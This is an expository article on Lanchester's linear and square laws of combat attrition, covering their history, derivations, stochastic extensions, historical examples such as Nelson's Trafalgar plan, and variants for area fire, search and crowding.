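# Lanchester's linear and square laws and the trade-off between numbers and quality

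## What the equations describe and who found them

Lanchester's laws are equations that describe how two fighting forces wear each other down. Frederick William Lanchester, an English engineer, published them in 1914, in the first months of the First World War. The equations can be used to work out when a larger force of weaker units beats a smaller force of stronger ones. Under the square law, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of each unit and to the square of its numbers, so doubling the numbers adds as much strength as quadrupling the quality. Under the linear law, doubling either one has the same effect. Which law applies depends on how the two sides fight.

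### The terms and the rate equations

A unit is whatever the model counts as one fighter: a soldier, a ship, an aircraft, a drone, or a running copy of an AI system. Attrition is the loss of units over time through enemy action. The force ratio is the number of units on one side divided by the number on the other. The equations represent quality as effectiveness, the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. Tougher units take more fire to destroy, which lowers the enemy's effectiveness, so toughness needs no separate variable.

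The equations cover two kinds of fire. With aimed fire, a unit shoots at an individual enemy it can see and switches to a new target when that one falls. With area fire, it shoots into a zone where it believes the enemy is, as artillery does when it shells a wood.

A worked example shows what the equations do. Osipov (1915), in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, set 1,000 riflemen against 800. The men are equally good shots, and each hits on average 0.04 of an enemy per interval of time, which is to say one man in 25 intervals. In the first interval the 800 hit 32 men and the 1,000 hit 40. The survivors then shoot at each other, and so on:

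| Interval | Side A at the start | Side B at the start | A's losses (4% of B) | B's losses (4% of A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 32 | 40 |
| 2 | 968 | 760 | 30 | 39 |
| 3 | 938 | 721 | 29 | 38 |
| 4 | 909 | 683 | 27 | 36 |
| 5 | 882 | 647 | 26 | 35 |
| After 5 | 856 | 612 | | |

Side A began with 1.25 men for each enemy soldier and now has 1.40. Its advantage keeps growing because fewer enemies inflict fewer losses, which leaves Side A with more rifles to reduce the enemy further.

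The table cheats slightly, because it lets a man who falls early in an interval go on shooting until the interval ends. Osipov therefore repeated the sum with intervals a quarter as long and a quarter of the hits in each, and the figures barely moved. As the intervals shrink further the results settle on a limit, here 859 and 615. A rate equation describes that limit directly. For forces of size A and B with effectiveness a and b, aimed fire gives

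dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

The first equation applies the first row of the table at every instant. Its left-hand side is the rate at which A changes. Its right-hand side is the number of enemy units still shooting times the number each destroys per unit of time, with a minus sign because A is shrinking.

If each of the 800 is one and a half times as effective a shot as an opponent, they still narrowly lose a fight to the finish, but if each is twice as effective, they win. The purpose of the laws is to find the tipping point between these two values.

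MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, showed that for aimed fire, counting an army in platoons instead of individual soldiers does not change the outcome. If we count one side in groups of ten, it has a tenth as many units, but each is ten times as effective and takes the enemy ten times as long to destroy. This no longer holds if ten men fighting together achieve more than ten men fighting separately, for instance by guarding each other's backs.

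### What the basic models assume

In their basic form the equations rest on assumptions that no real battle meets in full:

- All the units on one side are alike.
- Effectiveness stays constant from the first shot to the last, so nobody tires, learns or runs out of ammunition.
- No reinforcements arrive.
- Nobody retreats or surrenders.
- The fight ends when one side has no units left.

Constant effectiveness and no reinforcements are still standard assumptions, and *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) states both for its two isolated armies. The aimed-fire version also requires every surviving unit to be in action all the time. MacKay describes the result as a constant, bloody mêlée.

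Osipov and Lanchester both recognized that their equations simplified combat. Osipov pointed out that when one line is much longer than the other, the men on its ends have nobody in front of them to shoot at. He set the problem aside because real formations are seldom continuous. He also knew that armies rarely fight to annihilation, and estimated from history that a side gives up at roughly 20% casualties. His English translators, Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, comment that analysts still use such fixed breaking points although the idea has been discredited. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, Lanchester (1916) noted that a law about averages cannot hold strictly once only a few men remain.

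A more general objection is that calculating anything is ridiculous when morale, leadership and luck are all unknown. Lanchester answered that everybody calculates already, because newspapers and general staffs compare the numbers on each side, and counting is mathematics in its crudest form. This is a fair reply to somebody who compares numbers but objects to equations. However, only evidence from actual fighting could show that these particular equations are the right ones.

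### Chase, Fiske, Lanchester and Osipov

At least four people arrived at the idea within about thirteen years, and two of them were American naval officers. In 1902, J. V. Chase, then a lieutenant, wrote a paper that used calculus to analyze the effect of superior force in sea fights, and submitted it to the Naval War College. It stayed secret until 1972. The clue to its existence was a footnote in *The Navy as a Fighting Machine*, where Fiske (1916) wrote that he had recently learned that Chase had reached practically the same results before him. Wayne Hughes of the Naval Postgraduate School later drew attention to the footnote, and a 1988 reprint of Fiske's book includes Chase's paper.

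Bradley Fiske had published his own version in 1905, in "American Naval Policy", which won the US Naval Institute's essay prize for that year. His tables are much like the one above but use larger steps. In each period, a force does damage equal to a tenth of its own strength. When 1,000 meet 500, the larger side loses 159, compared with about 134 in Lanchester's continuous treatment, because Fiske's intervals are coarse. Fiske wanted to persuade his readers that a navy should be larger than it strictly needs to be. In his 1916 book, he calculated that against an enemy of 1,000, a force of 1,100 wins after 16 periods and loses 678, while a force of 2,000 wins after six and loses 317.

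*The Fiske Model of Warfare*, a letter to the journal *Operations Research*, concluded that Fiske had anticipated Lanchester's square law by about ten years. This seems a little generous, because Fiske had the mechanism but measured each side by a single figure, its "offensive power", which combined numbers and quality. He wrote that a strength of 1,000 against 900 could stand for ten ships against nine, or for two equal fleets whose commanders differed in ability in that proportion. Under aimed fire, the two cases have different results. If 900 men fight 1,000 equally good ones, the smaller force has 800 left after one of Fiske's periods. If 1,000 men are each nine-tenths as effective as their 1,000 opponents, they also lose 100, but the remaining 900 have the firepower of 810 of their opponents. The gap widens with every period, and the square law measures this difference between numbers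 and quality.

The same mistake has persisted in military teaching. MacKay describes a procedure that counts 1,000 troops and 20 tanks, with each tank weighted at 30, as a force of 1,600 units, and he rejects it for the same reason.

Lanchester's equations use a separate symbol for quality. His articles appeared in the British journal *Engineering* from September to December 1914, and the one containing the equations and the "n-square law" is dated 2 October. Taylor (1985), in *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory*, calls the law the best-remembered result of Lanchester's excursion into military theory. Lanchester republished the articles as a book in January 1916. He kept their text and order and printed the original dates above the chapters, explaining that plagiarists tend to publish one's work very soon after it is written.

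Between June and October 1915, the Russian journal *Voenniy Sbornik* (Military Collection) printed five articles by M. Osipov containing the same differential equations and square law as Lanchester's. Helmbold and Rehm, in the notes to their 1995 translation, judge that Osipov worked independently, because he claims priority in his preface, cites no earlier work of the kind, and wrote articles whose scope and originality suggest long thought beforehand. The missing citations are weak evidence, since a borrower might leave them out too. Osipov's mathematics is perhaps stronger evidence. He wrote out the survivors after one, two and three tiny intervals, noticed the pattern of Newton's binomial formula, and let the number of intervals go to infinity. The translators know of nobody else who solved the equations that way. The military historian Christopher Lawrence also thinks Osipov was probably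 unaware of Lanchester's work, but allows that the dates make it possible that he knew of it.

Some Russian writers go further and put Osipov first. Yusupov and Ivanov (2023), in *From the history of mathematical modeling military operations in Russia (1900–1917)*, date his models a year before Lanchester's theory. They give priority to whoever first published a finished study, so they count Lanchester's book but not his articles. The reason for excluding the articles is unclear, since Osipov's work was also a series of journal articles, and Lanchester's equations were in print eight months before the first of them. On the available evidence, Chase was the first to write the theory down, Fiske the first to publish a step-by-step version of it, and Lanchester the first to publish the rate equations and the square law.

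Lanchester showed which side wins and with how many survivors, and Osipov added explicit formulas for how many remain on each side at any moment. These were apparently the first in print. He also proved that tables calculated step by step approach the formulas as the steps shrink. He included artillery and machine guns, counting one cannon as worth about 100 infantrymen. This conversion is valid in his equations because he assumed that the guns suffer no losses. He tested the theory against 38 battles of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the results favoured an exponent lower than 2. According to Helmbold and Rehm, nothing comparable appeared for another 40 years.

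Nobody has established who he was. He wrote that he had no practical military experience, complained of the pressure of events, and hoped to return to the subject once peace was restored. Yusupov and Ivanov guess that he taught at a military school and was between 45 and 50 years old. His articles had no visible influence on Soviet military analysis, and a Soviet journal reprinted them only in 1988.

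### Ancient and modern combat

Lanchester came to the equations by contrasting ancient combat with combat using firearms. In ancient combat, as he pictured it, a man parries the sword in front of him, and one man ordinarily faces one man. A general may mass twice the enemy's numbers at some point on the field, but as long as the line holds, the extra men stand behind it and strike nobody. With firearms, men do not parry. The only defence against a rifleman is to shoot him first, and any number of rifles can fire at the same target. Concentration, or using many units against a few at the same time, therefore gives an immediate advantage, because each man on the smaller side comes under more fire than he can return.

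Lanchester admitted that he was describing extremes. Numbers also helped ancient armies when the enemy broke and ran, or through the pressure of a crowd, and archers could concentrate their shots much as riflemen do. But the extremes make the difference easy to see. Suppose 1,000 Blue soldiers fight an equally good Red army of 1,000 that is split into two halves, one half at a time. With swords, Blue loses about 500 men destroying the first half, so the second battle starts with about 500 men on each side. With rifles, Blue loses about 134 men to the first half, meets the second with 866, and destroys it with about 707 men left.

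## The square law: why numbers count twice

The number of Blue soldiers left after the two rifle battles follows from a quantity that stays constant while the armies shrink. To find it, start from the rate equations for aimed fire:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

The winner does not depend on how fast the clock runs, so time can drop out. Dividing the second equation by the first removes dt and the minus signs:

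dB/dA = aA/(bB).

The left-hand side is now the number of units B loses for each unit A loses. Multiplying out puts everything about B on one side and everything about A on the other:

bB dB = aA dA.

Integration adds up these tiny changes from the start of the fight to any later moment. The B dB terms add up to half the change in B², and the A dA terms to half the change in A². After doubling, this means that

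aA² − bB² = constant.

Lanchester also proved this geometrically for equally good units. Each army is represented by a square whose side length is the number of units in the army. When the sides shorten slightly, the square loses an area of twice the side times the amount removed. The larger army loses fewer units, but each loss removes more area because its square has longer sides. Both squares therefore lose the same area, and the difference between their areas stays constant.

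The result also very nearly holds when losses are calculated step by step, without calculus. In Osipov's table, 1,000² − 800² is 360,000, and one interval later 968² − 760² is 359,424. MacKay showed that each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ab, here 0.9984, which is close enough to 1 for the same conclusions to hold.

### Who wins, and with how many left

The products aA² and bB² are the fighting strengths of the two sides. Their difference cannot change sign, so the side that is stronger at the start stays stronger, and only the other side can fall to zero. If A is stronger, setting B to zero gives the number of A's survivors:

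√(A₀² − (b/a)B₀²),

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers.

Osipov's 1,000 riflemen therefore finish with √360,000 = 600 men when they fight 800 equally good ones to the end. To match the 1,000, the 800 would have to be (1,000/800)² = 1.5625 times as effective. If they are only 1.5 times as effective, they lose and leave 200 of the 1,000 standing, but if they are twice as effective, they win with about 374 men left. At exactly 1.5625 times, both sides shrink towards zero without ever reaching it.

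Numbers enter as a square because an extra unit helps in two ways. It adds its own fire, and it gives the enemy one more target, which draws fire away from everybody else. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of lecture notes, brings this out by writing the loss rate per head:

(1/A) dA/dt = −b × (B/A).

A unit's risk at any moment is the enemy's effectiveness times the number of enemies, divided by the number of units on its own side. Suppose side A doubles its numbers while the enemy stays the same. Twice as many units are shooting, and each lasts twice as long because it faces half as much fire, so the side delivers four times as much fire in total. Doubling each unit's effectiveness instead would only double the total, because each unit would be as exposed as before. To match doubled numbers, the original units would have to shoot twice as well and also take twice as much fire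 to destroy.

Lanchester reached the law by treating two forces as equally strong if their losses leave the ratio between them unchanged. Suppose 500 men with magazine rifles lose 100 while 1,000 men with single-shot rifles lose 200. The ratio is still one to two, so the forces are equally strong. In general, the ratio holds steady when both sides have the same loss rate per head, so that bB/A = aA/B, which gives aA² = bB². In this example, each of the 500 men must therefore be four times as effective as each of the 1,000.

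### How a lead grows and how long the fight lasts

In Osipov's table the larger side's advantage grew at every step. When both sides are equally effective, subtracting one rate equation from the other shows that the lead, A − B, grows in proportion to its own size. Adding the equations shows that the total, A + B, shrinks at the same percentage rate. Osipov's larger side begins with a lead of 200 men in a total of 1,800. The lead grows at 4% per interval and the total shrinks at 4%, so after about 27 intervals both are 600 and the smaller side has nobody left.

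When effectiveness differs, the same is true of √a·A − √b·B, which grows, and √a·A + √b·B, which shrinks. Both change at the rate k = √(ab). Combining them gives the size of A at any time t during the fight:

A(t) = ½[(A₀ − √(b/a)·B₀)e^(kt) + (A₀ + √(b/a)·B₀)e^(−kt)].

If A is the stronger side, the fight ends at the time

t = (1/2k) × ln[(√a·A₀ + √b·B₀)/(√a·A₀ − √b·B₀)].

At Osipov's rate of fire, 1,000 men need about 14 intervals to destroy 500 equally good opponents, and about 66 to destroy 990. In the longer fight, the larger side's lead grows from 10 men to 141 by the time the smaller side is destroyed. This is why Lanchester called the balance between equal forces unstable.

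*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat* summarizes the defence analyst Joshua Epstein's criticisms of two assumptions behind this runaway growth. The model does not allow a losing army to withdraw to limit its losses. It also assumes that the larger side never runs out of room, so the exchange ratio keeps improving in step with the force ratio however many attackers crowd around each defender. Both objections seem right and suggest that the equations exaggerate the later stages of a one-sided fight more than the early ones.

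### Defeat in detail

Soldiers call it defeat in detail when an army beats the parts of an enemy force one at a time. The square law can be used to calculate how many of the winner's troops survive. Suppose Blue has 1,000 troops and fights an equally effective Red army of 1,000, one half at a time. Beating the first half leaves Blue with about 866 troops, since 1,000² − 500² = 750,000, and 866 is roughly the square root of that. Beating the second half leaves about 707, the square root of 750,000 − 500² = 500,000.

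In another of Lanchester's examples, an army of 50,000 fights armies of 40,000 and 30,000, all equally well armed. If it fights them separately, in either order, the two sides are exactly matched, because 50² = 40² + 30², and a fight to the finish destroys both. If the smaller armies join up first, their 70,000 men have almost twice the strength of their opponent, since the ratio of 70² to 50² is 49 to 25. They win with about 49,000 men left, having lost about 21,000.

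Lanchester's historical examples were Napoleon's defeat of two Austrian armies near Verona before they could unite, and the Archduke Charles's defeat of the French generals Jourdan and Moreau on the Danube in 1796. These campaigns show the advantage of concentrating forces, but they cannot confirm the exponent of 2, because any exponent above 1 would also make it a mistake to split a force.

Splitting the enemy can reverse the result of a battle. MacKay considered a force with half the enemy's numbers whose units are three times as effective. Suppose 100 of these stronger units face 200 weaker ones. In a single battle the strengths are 3 × 100² = 30,000 and 200² = 40,000, so the weaker units win, with 100 left. If the stronger units can instead fight the weaker ones 100 at a time, they win both fights, with about 82 left after the first and 58 after the second.

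If a force of A units splits into N equal parts that fight in turn, each part has a strength of a(A/N)². The N parts together have a strength of aA²/N, so splitting cuts the force's strength by a factor of N. This result assumes that the enemy does not split. As MacKay points out, if both sides split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the outcome is the same as in one large battle.

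Lanchester took the rule to its limit, in which reinforcements arrive in a stream of tiny detachments and their combined strength falls to zero, however many men they add up to. With whole units the result is slightly less extreme, and 1,000 arriving one at a time have the strength of about 32 fighting together. By the equations, a force of 100 equally good units would destroy all 1,000 and lose about five. In reality it would lose roughly twice as many, because a lone soldier shoots at full rate until he is hit, whereas in the equations his fire weakens gradually. Lanchester restricted the conclusion to fighting in the open, where the larger force can bring all its weapons to bear, and excluded small forces that are hidden or dug in.

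Lanchester applied the square law to British naval policy. A country that keeps its battle fleet in two equal halves, too far apart to help each other, needs about 40% more ships to be as safe as with a single fleet, because each half must have 1/√2 of the single fleet's numbers. He thought even this was too low, because the enemy might go home for repairs after beating one half and before facing the other, and because the crews of the first half would know that their own government had sent them out to lose.

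In *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, Slavík and Švigler (2026) studied how a commander should divide a force among several battlefields when units cannot move between them once the fighting starts. Under the square law, each extra unit sent to a battlefield destroys more of the enemy than the one before, until no enemy is left there. For example, 50 units sent against 100 enemy units of equal quality destroy about 13 before being wiped out, while 100 units destroy all 100. Slavík and Švigler proved that a commander can destroy the most enemies by giving each battlefield either nothing or exactly enough units to clear it, except that one battlefield may receive the remainder.

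Choosing which battlefields to clear is harder. The problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The best choice also depends on the aim. Suppose a commander has 95 units and faces separate garrisons of 100 and 50. Sending all 95 against the larger garrison destroys about 69 enemies but clears neither battlefield. Sending 50 to clear the smaller one and 45 to the larger destroys about 61. If the units could move between fights, all 95 could defeat the 50 first and then attack the 100, destroying about 91 in total. If the commander has to clear every battlefield with as few losses as possible, and the survivors on each follow the square law, the best plan is to divide the force in proportion to the number each battlefield requires rather than concentrate it.

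### Nelson's plan for Trafalgar

Lanchester's most detailed example is the memorandum that Admiral Nelson issued to the British fleet on 9 October 1805, shortly before the Battle of Trafalgar. Nelson expected to have 40 ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. He planned to attack in two columns of 16 and a smaller column of eight. One large column would cut the enemy's line near its centre and the other about 12 ships from the rear, so that 32 British ships would attack the rear 23. The column of eight would keep the front 23 from coming to help. Sailing ships turned slowly, and in a light wind the front of the line might need hours to reach the fight.

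If the ships are equally good, the 32 British ships destroy 23 enemy ships and have the equivalent of √(32² − 23²), or about 22.2, left. Meanwhile the front half of the enemy fleet destroys the other eight British ships and has √(23² − 8²), or about 21.6, left. The British then win the final fight with the equivalent of five or six ships left. If all 46 enemy ships had been able to concentrate on all 40 British ones, the British would have lost and the enemy would have had about 23 ships left.

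In 1914 Lanchester presented this second calculation as the old way of fighting, but he corrected himself in the 1916 book. By custom, two fleets sailed in parallel lines and fought ship against ship, and the larger fleet used its spare ships to double up on the enemy's rear. So 34 British ships would fight 34 of the enemy evenly, and the remaining six would face 12. The enemy would have about 10.4 ships left, although Lanchester noted that the 12 would probably finish early and join the main fight, which would bring the number of survivors back towards 23. Nelson's plan looks less remarkable after this correction, but it still turns a defeat into a narrow victory.

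Lanchester was struck by how closely the plan fits the theory. A single cut weakens a fleet most when it divides the fleet into equal halves. To beat two halves of 23 ships in turn, a fleet needs 23 × √2, or 32.5 ships, and Nelson assigned 32. Lanchester suggested that Nelson must have had an equivalent way to work out the numbers, but allowed that experience could have led to the same arrangement. The evidence for such a calculation is thin, because an admiral would also get columns of 16, 16 and eight by dividing 40 ships into two-fifths, two-fifths and one-fifth.

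The battle itself is not much of a test of the square law either. The British had 27 ships against 33 and attacked in two columns instead of the planned three, while the light wind kept the front of the enemy line out of the action. The British lost no ships. A calculation based on equal quality cannot produce that result, so superior gunnery and seamanship must explain much of it.

Some naval officers doubted that concentrating fire was practical with modern guns. One high-ranking officer told Lanchester that two ships could not usefully fire at the same target, because neither could tell whose shells were missing. The officer said that if he had two ships against two, he would keep one out of action at first. Lanchester replied that a gunnery officer knows to a fraction of a second when his own shells should land, and can identify their splashes by timing. He accepted that concentrating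 fire would moderately reduce accuracy.

If 20 ships concentrate their fire on ten equal opponents, about 17 of the 20 survive, but only ten do if the ships fight one-on-one. Concentrating fire is therefore the better choice unless sharing targets reduces the larger fleet's hits by more than two-thirds.

### What chance adds

So far the stronger side has won every time. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* criticizes the basic equations for exactly this, because real battles are often unpredictable. The simplest remedy keeps the same rates of fire but lets chance decide who falls next. *Theory of Combat*, a paper in *Operations Research*, works through the battle one casualty at a time. When A units face B units, the next loss falls on B with probability

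aA/(aA + bB),

and otherwise on A. A side's chance of winning from any position is the average of its chances from the two positions that can come next, weighted by how likely each one is. Starting from the smallest fights, anybody can build up the larger ones in this way.

Take one unit against two equally good ones. It has a one-in-three chance of scoring the first hit, and if it does, an even chance in the duel that follows. It therefore wins one time in six. Against three opponents, its chance is one in 24. Hankin (2024), in *Discrete Lanchester attrition models*, tabulated the exact chances for up to nine units on each side. For larger forces, Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, derived both an exact formula and a much simpler approximation. If S and T stand for the fighting strengths aA² and bB², the approximation becomes

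θ = √3 × (S − T) / (2√(S²/A + T²/B)).

A's chance of winning is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below θ standard deviations.

For 12 units against 10 of equal quality, the strengths are 144 and 100. This makes θ about 0.73 and gives the larger side a 77% chance. The exact figure is 76.8%, so the smaller side wins almost a quarter of the time. With ten times as many units on both sides, the difference in strength grows a hundredfold but the spread due to luck grows only about 32-fold. The smaller side's chance drops to about 1%. The same thing happens at other force ratios:

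| Force ratio | Units on each side | Smaller side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 2 against 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 to 1 | 4 against 2 | 8.1% |
| 2 to 1 | 6 against 3 | 4.2% |
| 2 to 1 | 8 against 4 | 2.2% |
| 6 to 5 | 12 against 10 | 23% |
| 6 to 5 | 60 against 50 | 5% |
| 6 to 5 | 120 against 100 | 1% |

Chance can still decide a battle between large forces if they are nearly equal. Under the basic equations, 1,000 men beat 990 with 141 survivors, but when chance is included, the 990 win about 35% of the time. The 1,000 need a lead of about 42 men to have a 95% chance of victory.

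The formula also shows that luck matters more when one side has a few very strong units. Suppose 1,000 units face an enemy with 90% of their fighting strength. If the enemy has about 949 units of the same quality, it wins roughly 2% of the time. If it has 30 units that are each 1,000 times as effective, its chance of winning is about 30% by the approximation, because a single exchange can greatly change the strength of so small a force.

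Including chance also gives a sensible answer for equal forces, where the basic equations leave no survivors and no end to the fight. By Kearney and Martin's formula, the winner of a fight between two forces of 1,000 has about 187 units left on average. The number of survivors grows only as the armies' size to the power of 3/4, so the winner of a fight between two forces of a million would keep only about 3% of its units. An early lead is also less secure than in the basic equations. The weaker side must draw level before it can win, and each side then has about an even chance, so the weaker side draws level about twice as often as it wins. In the fight of 12 against 10, the larger side wins 77% of the time but stays ahead throughout only about 54% of the time.

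A small lead in numbers matters more when fleets can surrender. Hankin studied fleets that surrender as soon as they are two ships behind. Under this rule, a fleet that starts with one more ship than its opponent wins about three times in four, even if both fleets are very large. In a fight to the finish, the advantage of one extra ship approaches zero as the fleets grow.

The near-certainty for large forces depends on the kind of luck in the model. Luck in individual casualties averages out over thousands of shots, but bad weather, a commander's misjudgement or false intelligence can affect a whole army at once, and these do not average out. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* cites such events as reasons to add random noise to the equations, and makes the noise grow in proportion to the size of the armies. In that version, multiplying both armies by ten leaves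 the odds unchanged.

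## The linear law and what decides which law applies

The square law holds because an extra unit both adds fire and draws enemy fire away from the others. Many kinds of fighting remove one of these benefits. The linear law then applies, and a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square.

The linear law is easier to derive than the square law. Suppose the exchange ratio never changes, so that side A always loses b units in the time it takes side B to lose a. Then a dA = b dB at every moment, and adding up the changes from the start of the fight gives

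aA − bB = constant.

Under the linear law, the fighting strengths are aA and bB. If A is the stronger side, it destroys the enemy and has A₀ − (b/a)B₀ units left. Osipov's 1,000 riflemen would have 200 left after destroying 800 equally good ones, compared with 600 under the square law. To match 1,000 opponents, 500 units would each have to be twice as effective, compared with four times under the square law.

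MacKay pointed out that the linear law holds whenever the two armies' loss rates stay in a constant ratio, even if the rates rise, fall or depend on the size of the armies. Kearney and Martin showed that multiplying both loss rates by a common factor changes how long a battle lasts but not who wins or how many survive. This is why duels, artillery bombardments and searches for a scattered enemy can all follow the linear law.

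### One-to-one duels

Suppose a battle line has room for n pairs of swordsmen, and the surplus men on both sides wait behind it to replace the fallen. The loss rates are

dA/dt = −bn and dB/dt = −an.

Dividing one equation by the other removes n, so the width of the line has no effect on who wins. Both armies shrink at a steady rate, and if B is the weaker side, its last man falls at time B₀/(an). With 100 pairs fighting and each man killing 0.04 of an enemy per interval, both sides lose four men per interval, and an army of 800 lasts 200 intervals. Lanchester added in a footnote that the last few men of the losing side would each face more than one opponent. This makes the final stage of the battle slightly closer to the square law, but has little effect on the result.

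The fight ends in finite time because the line keeps its width. If the line shrinks with the smaller army, so that each man in that army always has exactly one opponent, the killing slows as the army shrinks. In the equations the fight then never ends, although the number of survivors on the winning side approaches the same value as with a fixed width.

Upsets are more common in duels than under aimed fire, when everybody can shoot at everybody. Between equally good fighters, each duel is like a coin toss. If 12 fight 10 in duels, the 12 win about 67% of the time, compared with 77% under aimed fire. If 120 fight 100, the smaller side wins about 9% of the time in duels, compared with 1% under aimed fire.

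### Area fire

An artillery shell covers a fixed patch of ground. If it lands at random in a wood, the number of soldiers it hits depends on how many are in the wood, so twice as many soldiers suffer twice the losses. The loss rates are therefore proportional to the numbers on both sides:

dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB.

Dividing one equation by the other cancels the product AB and gives the linear law again. But a and b now have different meanings. Under aimed fire, a is the number of enemy units that one unit of A destroys per unit of time, whereas here it is the share of the enemy force that one unit of A destroys in that time.

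*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* calls the duel form the First Linear Law and the area-fire form the Second, and the two reach the same result for opposite reasons. In the duel form, a surplus swordsman waiting behind the line is safe but does no damage. Under area fire, a surplus gunner does damage from the start but does not make his comrades safer, because each soldier's risk is bB regardless of how many there are, whereas under aimed fire it would be bB/A.

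Battles also end differently under the two forms. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi, 2021) gives the explicit solution for area fire, in which the losing side shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Suppose 1,000 gunners and 800 equally good ones shell each other, and each side initially loses 40 men per interval. The 800 fall to 400 after about 18 intervals, to 80 after 103, and to a single man after 508, because more and more shells land on empty ground. Under aimed fire, at Osipov's rates, the 800 were gone after 27 intervals.

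MacKay includes the size of the ground in the equations and finds that a force using area fire has a strength inversely proportional to the area over which the enemy has spread out. An army that spreads over twice the area therefore halves the strength of an enemy using area fire.

Lanchester assumed that the area an army occupies does not depend on its numbers. The conclusion changes if a larger army takes up more ground. Suppose every soldier needs the same amount of space. Doubling an army then doubles its fire and halves the fraction of it that each enemy shell kills, so its strength at the start is proportional to the square of its numbers. The exchange ratio stays fixed during the battle, but it now depends on the starting numbers. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally good opponents, they win with 1,000 − 800²/1,000 = 360 left, which lies between the linear law's 200 and the square law's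 600. Area fire therefore makes strength proportional to numbers when the ground is fixed, as it would be for two garrisons in forts of a given size, but not when the ground grows with the army.

Even soldiers who aim at individual positions can produce losses that follow the linear law. Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, describes a model by Schreiber in which an army may not know which enemies it has already hit. At worst, it keeps firing equally at all the original positions, including those where nobody is left, so its rate of success falls in proportion to the number of enemies remaining. At best, it moves all its fire to the survivors. Going from the worst case to the best doubles an army's fighting strength, which is equivalent to having 41.4% more units.

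Schreiber used the model to argue for better intelligence and communications. Taylor notes two weaknesses in the model. Mobile units do not stay in their original positions, and battle damage would worsen intelligence and communications as the fight went on. The first weakness affects the calculation more, since an army may fire at positions its enemy has already left.

### Targets that take time to find

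Slavík and Švigler describe the area-fire equations as a model of two dispersed forces searching for each other. These units aim at individual enemies but spend most of their time looking for them, and finding one takes longer as fewer remain.

Suppose one unit would need 1,000 minutes to find a single enemy hidden in the area, and ten minutes to destroy it. With 1,000 enemies in the area, finding one takes about a minute, so each unit destroys about 5.5 enemies an hour. Halving the number of enemies barely changes that rate, as under ordinary aimed fire. With only ten enemies left, finding one takes 100 minutes and the rate is about 0.55 an hour. Halving their number now nearly halves the rate, as under area fire. The same units with the same weapons can therefore begin a battle close to the square law and end it close to the linear law.

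When search and destruction both take time, the loss rates give side A a fighting strength of

SA + ½hA²,

where S is the time one enemy unit needs to find a single unit of A, and h is the time it then needs to destroy it. Side B's strength has the same form, and the side with the larger total wins. Being hard to find adds strength in proportion to numbers, while being hard to destroy adds strength in proportion to their square. With the times in the example, the two terms are equal for a force of 200. Much larger forces fight mainly by the square law and much smaller ones mainly by the linear law.

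### When only a few attackers can reach each target

A simple limit on the number of attackers shows how much Epstein's objection about crowding matters. Suppose that at most k attackers can reach any one target. Let A be a large force of weaker units, with more than k of them for each enemy. Only kB of A's units can then attack, and the rest have to wait:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −akB.

Both losses are proportional to B, which cancels out. This gives a linear law in which A's effectiveness is multiplied by k:

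akA − bB = constant.

Side A loses b/(ak) units for each enemy it destroys, and so bB₀/(ak) units to destroy the whole enemy force. If k is 1, each unit of the smaller force fights a duel with one opponent. The square law applies again if the force ratio falls to k, because every surviving unit of A can then attack.

Suppose 1,000 weaker units fight 100 stronger ones, each 16 times as effective. Under the square law, the weaker side wins and loses about 83 units. If at most three weaker units can attack the same target at once, their side still wins but loses about 533.

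If each of the 100 is 36 times as effective, the limit changes which side wins. Under the square law, the weaker side would win with 800 units left. With the limit, it loses 12 units for each enemy destroyed, but it starts with only ten per enemy. The force ratio therefore falls, reaching three to one when about 67 weaker units face 22 stronger ones. From then on, all the remaining weaker units can attack, so the square law applies, and they lose. About 19 of the stronger units survive.

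The limit changes the winner only if the stronger units are more than k² times as effective as the weaker ones. Below that threshold, the square law's break-even force ratio, √(b/a), is less than k, so at break-even all the weaker units can attack and the limit doesn't affect who wins. With k = 3, the threshold is nine, and matching units that are 36 times as effective takes 12 weaker units for each stronger one, instead of six under the square law. Crowding therefore mainly increases the losses of a large army of slightly inferior units, but an army that relies on huge numbers to beat far better units may lose because of it.

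The limit may also apply to a whole army rather than to each target, for example when a narrow front has room for only so many guns. Kearney and Martin describe this with a curve on which an army's firepower grows with its numbers and then levels off. If it levels off at the firepower of 100 units, 1,000 units beat 800 equally good ones with about 269 left, which is close to the linear law's result. Armies much smaller than 100 units would follow the square law.

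### A small, strong force among many targets

MacKay considered a small, very effective force surrounded by so many weaker enemies that it never has to look for a target. He argued that the larger force may be unable to make its numbers tell in the early stages. If A is the large force and B the small one, his equations are

dA/dt = −bB × (A/A₀) and dB/dt = −aB.

The large force at first loses units as fast as it would under aimed fire, and its losses slow down as targets become scarcer. Each unit of the small force runs the same risk however many enemies there are. When half of the small force is left, the large one has shrunk to

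A₀ × exp(−bB₀/(2aA₀)).

Suppose 100 units face 10,000, and each of the 100 is 400 times as effective as an opposing unit. Under the square law, the larger force is 25 times as strong and would lose about 200 units. Under the linear law, the smaller force is four times as strong. In MacKay's equations, the larger force has shrunk to about 1,350 by the time the smaller is down to 50.

MacKay points out that the small force may still lose, because the ordinary aimed-fire equations apply in the later stages. If they start to apply when 50 of its stronger units are left, the larger force wins with about 900 survivors. If they start to apply only when 25 are left, the larger force still has about 498 of its weaker units, and the two sides are almost exactly even. The result therefore depends on how soon the larger force can concentrate its fire.

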